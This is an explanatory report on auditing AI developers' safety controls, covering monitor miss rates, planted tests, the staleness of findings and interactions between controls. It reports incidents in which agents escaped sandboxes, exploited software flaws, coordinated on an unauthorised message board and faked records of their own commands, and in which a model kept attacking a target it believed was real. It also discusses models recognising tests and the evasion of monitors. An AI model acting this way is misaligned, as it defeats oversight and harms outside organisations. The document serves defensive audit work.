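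An auditor who relies on an earlier test of an automated control needs other evidence that the rule stayed fixed and kept running. The PCAOB lets financial auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that the control hasn't changed and if the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective. The auditor also has to check the data that the program uses, because an engineer can change what a filter allows by adding an address to its approved list, without changing its code.

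A monitor built on a trained model needs more than one test, because it makes a judgement about each action. It might flag a plain command to copy the weights but miss a script that does the same thing in six steps. The auditor therefore needs measurements of the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that it flags.

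An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness, so the auditor should report a rate for each threat path. Suppose testers plant 400 attempts to delete backups and 100 attempts to copy weights, the more serious harm. If the monitor catches every attempt to delete backups but misses 20 attempts to copy weights, its overall miss rate is 4%, but its miss rate for copying weights is 20%.

False alarms matter because a person has to review each one. If the invented developer's agents take 48,000 harmless actions a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 480 review requests, but the one reviewer on duty can properly handle only 288. Raising the monitor's threshold might halve the false alarms to 240, but it would probably also make the monitor miss more dangerous actions. The auditor should measure both rates at the threshold the developer uses. Otherwise, the developer could quote its miss rate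 from a strict setting and its false-alarm rate from a lenient one.

The rates also depend on which model the monitor is watching. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how well one model could review an agent's actions and detect whether it was pursuing a second task alongside its assigned one. METR (2026) reported in February that detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models, so a miss rate measured on last year's agents may be too low for a stronger agent. METR also measured the effect of letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning. An auditor should therefore record which models were tested and what the monitor could see.

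### Real events and planted tests

An auditor can measure these rates using logged real events or planted test cases. Real events reflect working conditions such as deadlines and tired reviewers, but dangerous ones may be very rare. Suppose one in 10,000 unflagged actions is dangerous. A random sample of 2,995 unflagged actions would have about a three-in-four chance of containing no dangerous ones. An auditor who found none would learn that few unflagged actions are dangerous, but almost nothing about whether the monitor can catch dangerous actions.

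Planted tests solve this problem because the testers know which actions are dangerous and can create as many as they need. For example, they might have an agent copy a dummy file labelled as model weights and see whether the monitor flags the action and the reviewer rejects it. The invented developer already runs these tests regularly. The auditor can inspect the results, but should also plant some cases independently, in the live system and at times the staff don't know about.

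The main weakness of planted tests is that they cover only the tricks testers think of. The sampling arithmetic is also valid only if the tests are independent and resemble the real threat. Fifty-nine slight variations of one trick are closer to one test than to 59, because a monitor that catches the first will probably catch the rest.

Another weakness is that a model may recognise the test. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. This matters most when the test depends on what the agent chooses to do. Suppose an auditor gives an agent 300 chances to break a rule and it never does. The upper bound on its rate of rule-breaking is then 1%. But if the agent recognised 240 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 60 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and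 the bound rises to just under 5%. The auditor rarely knows how many tests the agent recognised, so they usually can't calculate the true bound.

An agent that recognizes a test can also make a monitor look better than it is. It might make a clumsy attempt that any monitor would catch, while an agent trying to avoid detection during real work would be more careful. METR argued that traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't establish whether further training is simply making models better at evading monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

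Testers can avoid relying on the agent's choices by scripting the dangerous actions themselves, but scripted actions may look unlike anything a real agent would do. An auditor can check for this by running known real incidents through the same monitor. If the monitor catches 98% of the scripted actions but only six of ten real incidents, the scripted actions are probably too easy to catch.

### The investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026

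Outside researchers faced many of these problems when they examined OpenAI's records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, was a METR contractor. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models.

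OpenAI and the investigators had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also couldn't retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for each dataset.

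The first two visits showed why completeness matters. OpenAI had selected the original set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found which agent wrote the message for only three. OpenAI later did so for six, and its larger test suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

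For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Some were already in the first set. The investigators repeated their test with another 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent, though some of those six were only likely matches. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. If all 99 matches are right, the sample gives an upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages from agents outside the dataset, which only just supports a figure above 95%. Because many transcripts had missing parts, Wijk and colleagues estimated that the data captured a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

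The investigators learned only on the third visit, from fuller data, that agents had successfully faked some of the records of their own commands. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small and obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs therefore has to test whether an agent could have altered them.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked some of this work by hand but relied substantially on the agents' judgement. In effect, they were using a model-based monitor of their own, and it both raised false alarms and missed real cases. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Another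 search, for tampering with transcripts, missed cases that the investigators already knew about. They could find false alarms by checking a search's results, but they had no comparable way to count everything it had missed.

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, which could make deceptive behaviour sound innocent. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They still judged that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI help.

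OpenAI set the scope's dates as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned fixes. Each of these would be a scope limitation for an auditor of safety controls. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, but the investigators didn't see that report before publication or check its claims.

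OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that the report noted every removal important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The investigation is strong evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, but it did not test whether any of OpenAI's controls worked over a period. In a separate exercise, METR and Redwood staff found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitors. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called on AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, The Decoder reported. Auditors could use such a log as a list of real events to test, but they would still have to check that it was complete.

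## How long do the findings of an early phase stay valid?

A finding stays valid until something it depended on changes, so its age is only a rough guide. In the invented example, the auditor tests the developer's sandbox in phase 1, and the finding covers the sandbox, the models inside it and the staff who ran it between January and March. By 31 December, the date of the conclusion, the developer may have rewritten the sandbox or put a much stronger model in it, so the auditor has to check whether the finding still holds.

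### How financial auditors extend a finding

Under the PCAOB standard on auditing controls, the amount of roll-forward work a financial auditor does after an interim test depends on the control and its test results, the strength of the interim evidence, the length of the remaining period, and the possibility of significant changes since the test. Under *AS 2301*, a companion PCAOB standard on responding to risks in a company's accounts, the amount also depends on how heavily the auditor plans to rely on the control.

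If the risk that a control has stopped working is low, inquiry alone might be enough for the roll-forward, because the auditor has already tested the control and is only extending the result. An auditor of an AI developer should rarely rely on inquiry alone, though, because the person asked may not know that another team changed a setting.

A reasonable December roll-forward for the invented developer's filter on outgoing traffic would start with the copy of the filter's code and approved addresses that the auditor saved in March. The auditor would compare that copy with the current version, ask the owner about outages, check the answer against the filter's logs, and try one forbidden transfer. The review of flags would take the auditor more work because people do the reviewing. The auditor would sample flags from October to December and decide some of them again from the original logs.

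If the control has changed significantly, the auditor needs evidence about the new version. The old finding still describes the months before the change, so a conclusion about the whole year needs separate evidence for each version.

When financial auditors rely on a control to reduce their other checks on the accounts, *AS 2301* requires evidence that the control worked during the entire period of reliance. An auditor of safety controls should adopt the same rule, because the audit's conclusion has to cover the whole period.

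Controls can also change between the date of the conclusion and the date of the report. Suppose the developer gives its agents a new tool in January and the auditor signs the report on 20 February. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors must ask management about changes in this interval and examine documents such as new internal audit reports. If a later event has a material effect but its causes didn't exist on the date of the conclusion, as with the new tool, the auditor adds a paragraph explaining it. If the event shows that the controls were already materially weaker on that date, the opinion must be adverse. This could happen if someone discovered in January that the sandbox had been open since November.

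### Evidence from earlier years

Under *AS 2301*, US auditors can use evidence from past audits to reduce this year's testing, but they should still obtain some new evidence each year about the design and operation of every control they rely on. How much they need depends on factors such as the results of earlier tests, the complexity of the control, changes in key staff, and changes in the volume or nature of the transactions it handles.

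ISA 330, the corresponding international standard, lets auditors use old evidence for longer. If a control hasn't changed since it was last tested, auditors must test it at least once every three audits. They must confirm that it hasn't changed by combining inquiry with observation or inspection, and they must test some controls every year to avoid doing all the testing in a single year. However, if they rely on controls over a significant risk, they must test those controls in the current period.

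The rule is stricter for significant risks because a mistake about them can do more harm. The PCAOB standard requires more evidence when a control is more likely to be ineffective and when a material weakness is more likely to result. An outdated finding about the controls on model weights might hide an irreversible loss. Auditors can also time their tests according to the risk. For fraud, *AS 2301* suggests testing closer to the end of the period or to the points when fraud is more likely. For an AI developer, the comparable points might be the first weeks after a new model starts internal use.

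A three-year rotation would be far too slow for most controls on AI agents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, about ten would come out in three years, and two or three in the nine months between the invented developer's first phase and its conclusion.

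### Changes that reopen a finding

Before phase 1 begins, the auditor and the developer can agree on a list of changes that will reopen a finding. The list should include the following six.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Design judgements that assumed what the old model could or would do | Redraw the threat paths and repeat the planted tests with the new model |
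| A new tool or permission | The finding that the monitor and the credential limits cover every route to a harm | Try to produce each forbidden effect with the new tool |
| A retrained monitor | Its measured miss rate and false-alarm rate | Measure both again for each threat path |
| A changed threshold | The same two rates, and the reviewers' workload | Measure the rates at the new setting and recalculate the number of requests |
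| An incident | Findings about every control that should have stopped it | Trace the failure and look for it elsewhere |
| A reorganised team | The finding that reviewers have enough time, skill and authority | Interview the new owner and sample decisions made since the change |

Unlike the other changes, an incident may show that a finding was wrong from the start. If an agent escapes the sandbox in November through a gap that was already there in February, the auditor missed the gap in phase 1. The auditor has to correct the earlier finding and should ask whether the same test missed gaps in other controls.

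Reorganisations are easy to overlook because no software changes. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic doubling its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and argue that restructuring on this scale can make a company depart from its established processes. At the invented developer, a new manager might combine the flag reviewers with the customer support team. The written procedure would stay the same, but the reviewers might now report to someone who judges them by how quickly they clear the queue.

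Not every change needs a full retest. The auditor can simply note a change to the colours on the reviewers' screen, but should repeat the tests of how reviewers decide if the developer changes which information the screen shows. A written rule, agreed in advance, for which changes require retesting is useful because a developer close to a deadline has a reason to call every change minor.

### When the control stays the same and the model improves

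A control can become inadequate even if nobody changes it. In the PCAOB standard's example, an accounting program designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive amounts stops being effective when negative amounts start to appear. The standard's model audit report also includes a warning that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions".

How long a finding about an AI developer's control stays valid often depends most on the abilities of the model the control guards against. Suppose a developer's emergency shutdown stops every agent within ten minutes of an alarm. In March, the fastest agent needs two hours to find and copy the model weights, so the shutdown is fast enough. In October, a new model can do it in six minutes. The March finding about the shutdown's operation is still accurate, since it still works in ten minutes every time. But the finding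 about its design has expired, because the agent would finish four minutes before the shutdown did.

A better model can also overload a control simply because people use it more. If researchers find the new model useful and run three times as many agents, approval requests might rise from 480 to 1,440 a day. The reviewers, rules and software would be the same, but each request would get a third of the attention.

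The auditor should therefore record the assumptions behind each design judgement, with figures where possible. For the shutdown, the auditor would record the assumption that an agent needs at least an hour to copy the weights. When a new model arrives, testers can measure how long it takes to copy them and compare the result with that figure. Without the figure, the auditor would have to reconstruct the reasoning from March before deciding whether to change the finding.

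### How many findings survive the year

Suppose each of the invented developer's 20 controls has a 10% chance of a material change in any month. The chance that a control remains unchanged for *m* months is 0.9^*m*. If the auditor finishes each phase on the last day of its quarter, the following findings still describe the current control on 31 December:

| Phase | Months since the test | Share of controls unchanged | Expected number out of five |
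|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Containment | 9 | 39% | 1.9 |
| 2. Monitoring | 6 | 53% | 2.7 |
| 3. Human response | 3 | 73% | 3.6 |
| 4. Security and release | 0 | 100% | 5.0 |

About 13 of the 20 findings still describe the developer's current controls. Roughly seven describe controls that the developer has since changed, and without a record of changes the auditor doesn't know which seven. The changes may have improved the controls, but the auditor has no evidence that they did.

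The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 10% a month. At 5%, about 16 findings would still describe the current control, compared with fewer than ten at 20%. The calculation also assumes that every control changes at the same rate, that changes in one month don't affect the chance of changes in the next, and that nothing in the last group changes after its test. If one software update alters several controls, the average number of findings that still hold is still 13, but the number in a particular year could be much higher or lower.

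The figure of 13 applies only to the controls as they were on 31 December, but the auditor's conclusion is meant to cover the whole year. A test in phase 4 doesn't show how a control worked in February. Whichever phase a control belongs to, it has a 39% chance of staying the same throughout the nine months outside the quarter in which the auditor tests it. Even if no control changes during its own test quarter, the auditor would have tested the version in use all year for only about eight of the 20 controls.

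Both figures are also optimistic because they count only changes to the controls. If a more capable model arrives in November, the auditor may have to reconsider the design of all 15 controls from the first three phases, including unchanged ones.

Gomez and colleagues rate how quickly findings lose value, from fast for tests of a model's behaviour, through medium for systems such as logging and access control, to slow for governance arrangements such as who may approve a release. An auditor can use these ratings to order the phases. Suppose 20% of the monitoring controls change each month, but only 2% of the security and release controls do. In the original plan, the auditor tests monitoring by June and security and release by December, and about six of the ten findings still describe the current controls at year end. If the auditor swaps the two phases, about nine do.

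The swap has another advantage. The security and release group includes the approval of changes to safety settings, and the auditor can trust the developer's record of changes only if that control works. In the original plan, the auditor would use the record to extend findings from phases 1 to 3 before testing the control. It would be better to test change approval in the first quarter and again in each later one. But reordering the phases doesn't improve the figure of eight for the whole year, because each control is still untested for nine months of the year. The auditor has to test more often to improve that figure.

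### Fixed dates, retests after changes and continuous checks

Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors commonly review high-risk areas every year, moderate risks every 12 to 24 months and low risks every 24 to 36 months. They consider annual reviews suitable for governance and stable systems. Quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries, because each one can take several weeks and takes staff away from other work, including safety work. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing quarterly only in selected cases, for example after a serious incident or an unexpected gain in a model's capabilities.

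The audit plan can also go out of date. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, recommends reviewing the underlying risk assessment at least quarterly. Gomez and colleagues show why with two reports from Anthropic. In August 2025, the company described cyberattacks in which people using its model still directed the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An auditor who set the year's priorities in July might have spent too little time on controls against autonomous attacks.

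Retesting controls after they change directs effort to the findings most likely to be out of date. At the invented developer, the first three groups of controls would have about nine material changes between their tests and the end of the year. Retesting after each change would bring the total from 20 control tests to about 29, while testing all 20 controls every quarter would take 80. However, retesting after changes works only if the auditor hears about them. If the developer fails to report one in three, about three changed controls will not be retested, and the auditor may wrongly believe that every finding is current.

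Reviews also take time. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance. With a major release every 110 days, a review that begins on release day could take half the time until the next one. The developer should finish retesting the most dangerous threat paths before it makes the change, and the auditor can check whether it did.

Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. At the invented developer, a program could confirm every hour that the action monitor is running on each agent and that its threshold matches the approved value. It would catch a changed threshold within the hour, while a quarterly audit might take three months. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing the most responsive option but also the least mature, since it needs costly infrastructure, specialist staff and secure handling of large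 amounts of sensitive data. The software also can't measure how carefully a reviewer considered each flag.

These methods work best in combination, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Continuous checks can show the auditor what to retest, but the auditor still needs to examine every control on a fixed date each year, because some changes never appear in a log, such as when a team gradually stops taking alarms seriously.

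### Quarterly retesting in the AICPA and AIUC offering

One commercial service already combines two of these timetables. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The partners describe the service as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) explains that it combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, the start-up's own standard for agents, and includes quarterly retesting. Desai has a commercial interest because she runs the audit firm Schellman, which became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February.

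AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the audit firm collects evidence, according to Schellman (2026). The tests include thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. Sensiba (2026), another accredited firm, says the audit firm's work covers the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes quarterly technical retests between annual audits. A customer might therefore have test results from the past quarter but audit evidence that is ten months old. The retest could show that a new model version is easier to trick, but it might not show that the company has halved the number of people who read its alerts, because a test of the agent's behaviour doesn't examine staffing.

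AIUC-1 also has a narrower scope than an audit of a developer, because it assesses individual agents and agent systems. Zeltser points out that the vendor decides which agent to certify. A certificate for the invented developer's customer service agent would provide little evidence about the sandbox where the company trains its next model. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A buyer who does this each quarter can also see whether the certified version is still in use.

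Zeltser's main concern is AIUC's incentives. The company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Its founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, which gives them a reason to test strictly. This argument is sensible for losses that the insurance covers, but the incentive gives less protection against harms to people outside the contract. More frequent tests don't solve the problem, because the same company would run them all.

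### Whose data the continuous checks use

Continuous checks have a related weakness because they usually depend on the developer's own data. If the developer leaves a group of machines out of the feed, the auditor's program will still report that every monitor in the feed is working. Constant good results could even be more misleading than an annual audit because they look so thorough. Gomez and colleagues also mention the concern that automated audit tools need oversight themselves, which could lead to an "infinite regress" of tools checking other tools.

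Periodic audits also depend on logs that the developer kept. By the time an auditor arrives in December, the developer or an agent has had months to alter them. Continuous collection can reduce this risk. If the developer's systems send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each log file every hour, the auditor can later detect any edit without receiving the sensitive contents. The fingerprint doesn't show that the log was accurate when the system wrote it, which matters because some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their own commands in July 2026.

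The auditor can avoid an endless chain of checks by comparing the automated system's reports with information the developer's data team doesn't control, such as the computing bill. With a senior manager's permission, the auditor can also plant changes, such as a wrong threshold on one test monitor, and see whether the system reports them. If it reports all 12 changes planted over a year, the upper 95% confidence bound on its miss rate is still 22%. That result is too weak to justify dropping the periodic tests, but it gives the auditor some evidence that when the system reports no changes, there have been none.

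## What do separate reviews miss about controls that depend on one another?

Separate reviews can miss harms that get through because of how controls interact, even if every finding about a single control is correct and up to date. Controls interact when the working or failure of one changes what another achieves. The invented developer's auditor uses three different phases to examine the action monitor, the review of its flags and the approval of changes to its settings, and never tests them together.

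### Five kinds of interaction

In the simplest interaction, one control uses another's output. For example, if reviewers check the actions that a monitor flags, they can stop only those actions, and more false alarms leave them less time for each one.

Two controls can also share a cause of failure. Suppose the action monitor and the log of agents' actions read the same data feed. If the feed drops out for an hour, the monitor misses what the agents do in that time and the log doesn't record it. Two monitors can also miss the same thing because they rely on similar evidence. Business Today describes three layers in OpenAI's expanded monitoring: probes of a model's internal activity, reviewer models that read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that read the full transcript. The reviewer models and the investigative agents both depend heavily on what the model wrote, so misleading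 reasoning might fool both. The probes use different evidence and might still catch the problem.

In a third kind of interaction, each reviewer assumes that the other control compensates for a weakness. The sandbox's auditor finds a small gap and calls it minor because the monitor would catch any agent that used it. The monitor's auditor finds that it doesn't cover sandboxed runs and calls that minor because the sandbox contains them. Both judgements seem reasonable, but no further control would catch an agent that used the gap.

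Separate reviews can also miss a task that each team or company thinks is another's job. The monitoring team may think its job ends when it sends an alarm, while the research team thinks the security team answers alarms from test systems. One auditor may confirm that the alarms went out, and another may find that staff responded well to a sample of the alarms that reached the duty manager, but neither checks the alarms that went to an inbox nobody reads.

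One control can weaken another. A rule that protects confidential files may stop a reviewer from opening a folder that an agent is trying to send. An emergency shutdown that wipes the agents' machines may destroy the evidence that incident investigators need. An auditor who tests each control separately could reasonably give them all good reports.

### How many pairs the phases cover

A set of *n* controls contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the invented developer's 20 controls form 190 pairs. Each phase covers five controls, which form ten pairs, so the four phases cover 40 pairs. In the other 150 pairs (79%), the auditor never examines the two controls together. These pairs include the monitor with the review of its flags, and the monitor with the sandbox.

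Separate reviews miss a greater share of larger combinations. The 20 controls form 1,140 groups of three, and only 40 of those (3.5%) fall within a single phase. Many of these combinations don't matter. Reviewer training, for example, has little to do with the filter on outgoing traffic. But the developer grouped its controls by subject, and a threat path usually involves several subjects, so the combinations that do matter often span phases.

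### How often two controls fail together

Suppose the action monitor and the filter on outgoing traffic each miss 10% of attempts to send model weights outside the company. How often does an attempt get past both? The answer depends on how the filter handles the attempts that the monitor missed:

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(filter misses, given that the monitor missed)

The table shows what could happen in 1,000 attempts, of which the monitor misses 100.

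| Of the 100 attempts the monitor missed, the filter misses | Attempts that get past both | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 10, as it would if the two were independent | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 5% |
| All 100 | 100 | 10% |

In every row, the filter misses 100 of the 1,000 attempts. An auditor who tests the filter alone would measure a 10% miss rate each time and couldn't tell which row was true. In general, if two controls have miss rates *a* and *b*, their joint miss rate can be anything from the larger of 0 and *a* + *b* − 1 to the smaller of *a* and *b*.

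A developer that multiplies the two rates will claim to stop 99% of attempts. That is often too optimistic, because an attempt that is hard for one control to detect may be hard for the other too. The difference grows if an agent can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past both controls, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the chance per attempt is 5%, the chance over ten attempts is about 40%.

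The auditor can measure the joint rate by running the same cases through both controls. If the monitor misses 50 of 500 planted attempts and the filter misses 25 of those 50, the joint rate is about 5%. This takes no more cases than testing the controls separately. In a phased audit, the auditor can reuse the phase 1 cases in phase 2, provided the filter hasn't changed in the meantime.

### When every component works as specified

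Controls can let a harm through even if each one catches everything it was supposed to catch. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents can arise from interactions among components that all meet their specifications.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software was written to treat such a signal as touchdown, so it shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still above the surface. The legs and the software each worked as designed.

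Something similar could happen at the invented developer. Suppose the action monitor holds a suspicious command until a reviewer decides. The company's scheduling software treats any command that hasn't started within 20 minutes as crashed and retries it under the scheduler's own account, which the monitor doesn't scan because no agent uses it. Both systems work as specified, but the command runs without approval.

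Leveson traces many such accidents to flawed requirements, which an auditor can't find by checking each component against its own specification. The auditor has to start from the harm and ask how the system as a whole could allow it. Using Leveson's method, the auditor checks whether each command in a system would be dangerous if it were missing, given in the wrong circumstances, badly timed, or stopped too soon. An emergency shutdown, for example, might stop too soon if agents restart automatically when the alarm clears.

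Each control still needs its own tests under her argument. A sandbox with a security flaw is dangerous whatever other controls surround it, and incidents often involve both broken components and bad interactions between components.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved controls that depended on one another. OpenAI was using sandboxes without direct internet access to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online, and also used it to leave each other messages.

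OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox, but that the safeguards on its public products, such as classifiers and automatic review of risky actions, did not apply to these evaluations. The monitors that read models' reasoning did not apply either, although they covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and a significant majority of internal use of coding agents.

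An auditor who split the audit by subject could have accurately reported in one phase that OpenAI had validated the sandbox, and in another that its monitoring covered most internal coding use. Neither finding would have shown that the unmonitored work included tests in which agents with reduced safeguards were trying to break into software. To see that, the auditor would need a table with a row for each type of work and a column for each control. If a row has only one control marked, no other control protects that work when that one fails.

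According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the incident as a problem with the package service, blocked one route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed, and agents were back online by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company's technical report showed that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. An auditor who sampled only the July response might have found that the responders promptly repaired the fault they knew about.

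OpenAI concluded in its technical report that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". The company now wants several independent controls for each security objective, so that the safety of a piece of work doesn't depend on any single sandbox, network control or supporting service.

An auditor should test the claim that the new controls are independent. Two firewalls aren't independent if one stolen administrator password opens both, and two monitors aren't if the same engineer can switch both off.

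### Test environments run by an outside partner

Companies can also leave gaps when they share responsibility for controls. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error involving Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left a route to the internet open. The models reached real organisations' systems and attacked them as part of the exercise.

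IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems* attributes the open route to a misunderstanding between the two companies. It adds that Anthropic had switched off its public safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that the company says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. As at OpenAI, the test depended on isolation because other protections were off. Anthropic didn't discover the earliest incident, which was in April, until July.

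The instruction to the models made the failure worse. Telling a model that everything it can reach is simulated is harmless in a sealed environment, but in an unsealed one it removes a reason to stop. In the most serious incident, according to Hamit, a model came to think its target was probably real but continued, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Another model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The configuration error supports that description, but model behaviour also mattered, since one model continued despite its doubts.

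An audit of Anthropic might have accepted that Irregular was responsible for isolation, while an audit of Irregular might have accepted that Anthropic specified what it needed. Accountants partly solve this problem with SOC 2 reports, which can list the controls that a service provider assumes its customers operate. A customer's auditor can then check whether the customer operates them. For AI tests, the two companies could name one person who confirms before each run that the environment is offline. A program inside the environment could also try to reach a harmless outside address and cancel the run if it connects.

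Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and promised stricter checks on partners' infrastructure. This is a sensible way to close the gap, since two companies that each take full responsibility will both check. A partner with several customers can also spread a weakness among them. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, links similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta to testing by Irregular, which has started publishing detailed reports on their causes. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September.

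### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

A flaw that looks harmless alone can become serious when combined with another weakness. In July 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them because of the product's other protections.

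After further analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which uses planted text to take control of an agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

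Suppose one firm had reviewed the product's conventional security and another its resistance to hijacking. The security firm might have rated two flaws as low severity because it was relying on protections it wasn't testing, and the other firm might not have known about the flaws. CAISI's team had expertise in both fields and kept working after its first judgement. An auditor should treat "another control prevents this" as a claim to test before closing a finding.

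### Facebook's privacy assessments

Outside assessments can return good results for years while a serious harm takes place, as happened at Facebook. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued an order settling charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

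PwC examined areas such as risk assessment, staff training, security, service providers and outside app developers. It concluded that, from February 2015 to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. PwC's earlier assessments were also favourable.

In 2014, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that the app might have exposed the data of up to 87 million. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *The Guardian* reported on the data collection in December 2015, and Facebook asked those involved to confirm that they had deleted the data. The affair became a scandal in March 2018, after PwC had issued its favourable conclusion.

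Several controls were supposed to prevent this kind of misuse. Users had privacy settings, developers had to accept Facebook's policies, and Facebook could punish developers who broke those policies. But the settings let apps collect a user's data through the user's friends, so protection depended on developers obeying the policies, which depended on enforcement. In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers or their apps before giving them access, and that it enforced its policies inconsistently, often depending on whether it benefited financially from the developer.

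An assessor could have confirmed that developers accepted the policies and that Facebook punished some violations, and still missed the weakness in how these controls worked together. By the time Facebook discovered a violation, the data was already outside its control. To test the controls along the threat path, the assessor would have had to check what happens when a developer accepts the policies, collects friends' data and sells it.

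The problem was harder to see because Kogan collected most of the data during one two-year assessment period and the first press report came in the next. In a phased audit, that report should have led the auditors to reopen their earlier finding.

The public versions of PwC's reports leave out large sections, so outsiders can't tell what Facebook told PwC, which tests PwC ran, or how much of the failure came from examining controls separately. Weak evidence may have mattered as much as missed interactions between controls. The FTC's new order in 2019, which came with a $5 billion penalty, required assessors to gather facts and test controls themselves rather than rely primarily on management's statements. That should produce better evidence about each control, but an assessor could still follow the order without testing how the controls work together.

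### Phases and tests that follow a threat path

The hypothetical developer could organise its phases around threat paths. For the theft of model weights, one phase would cover the limits on agents' credentials, the action monitor, the review of each flag and the filter on outgoing traffic. These four controls form six pairs, only one of which falls within a single phase of the original plan.

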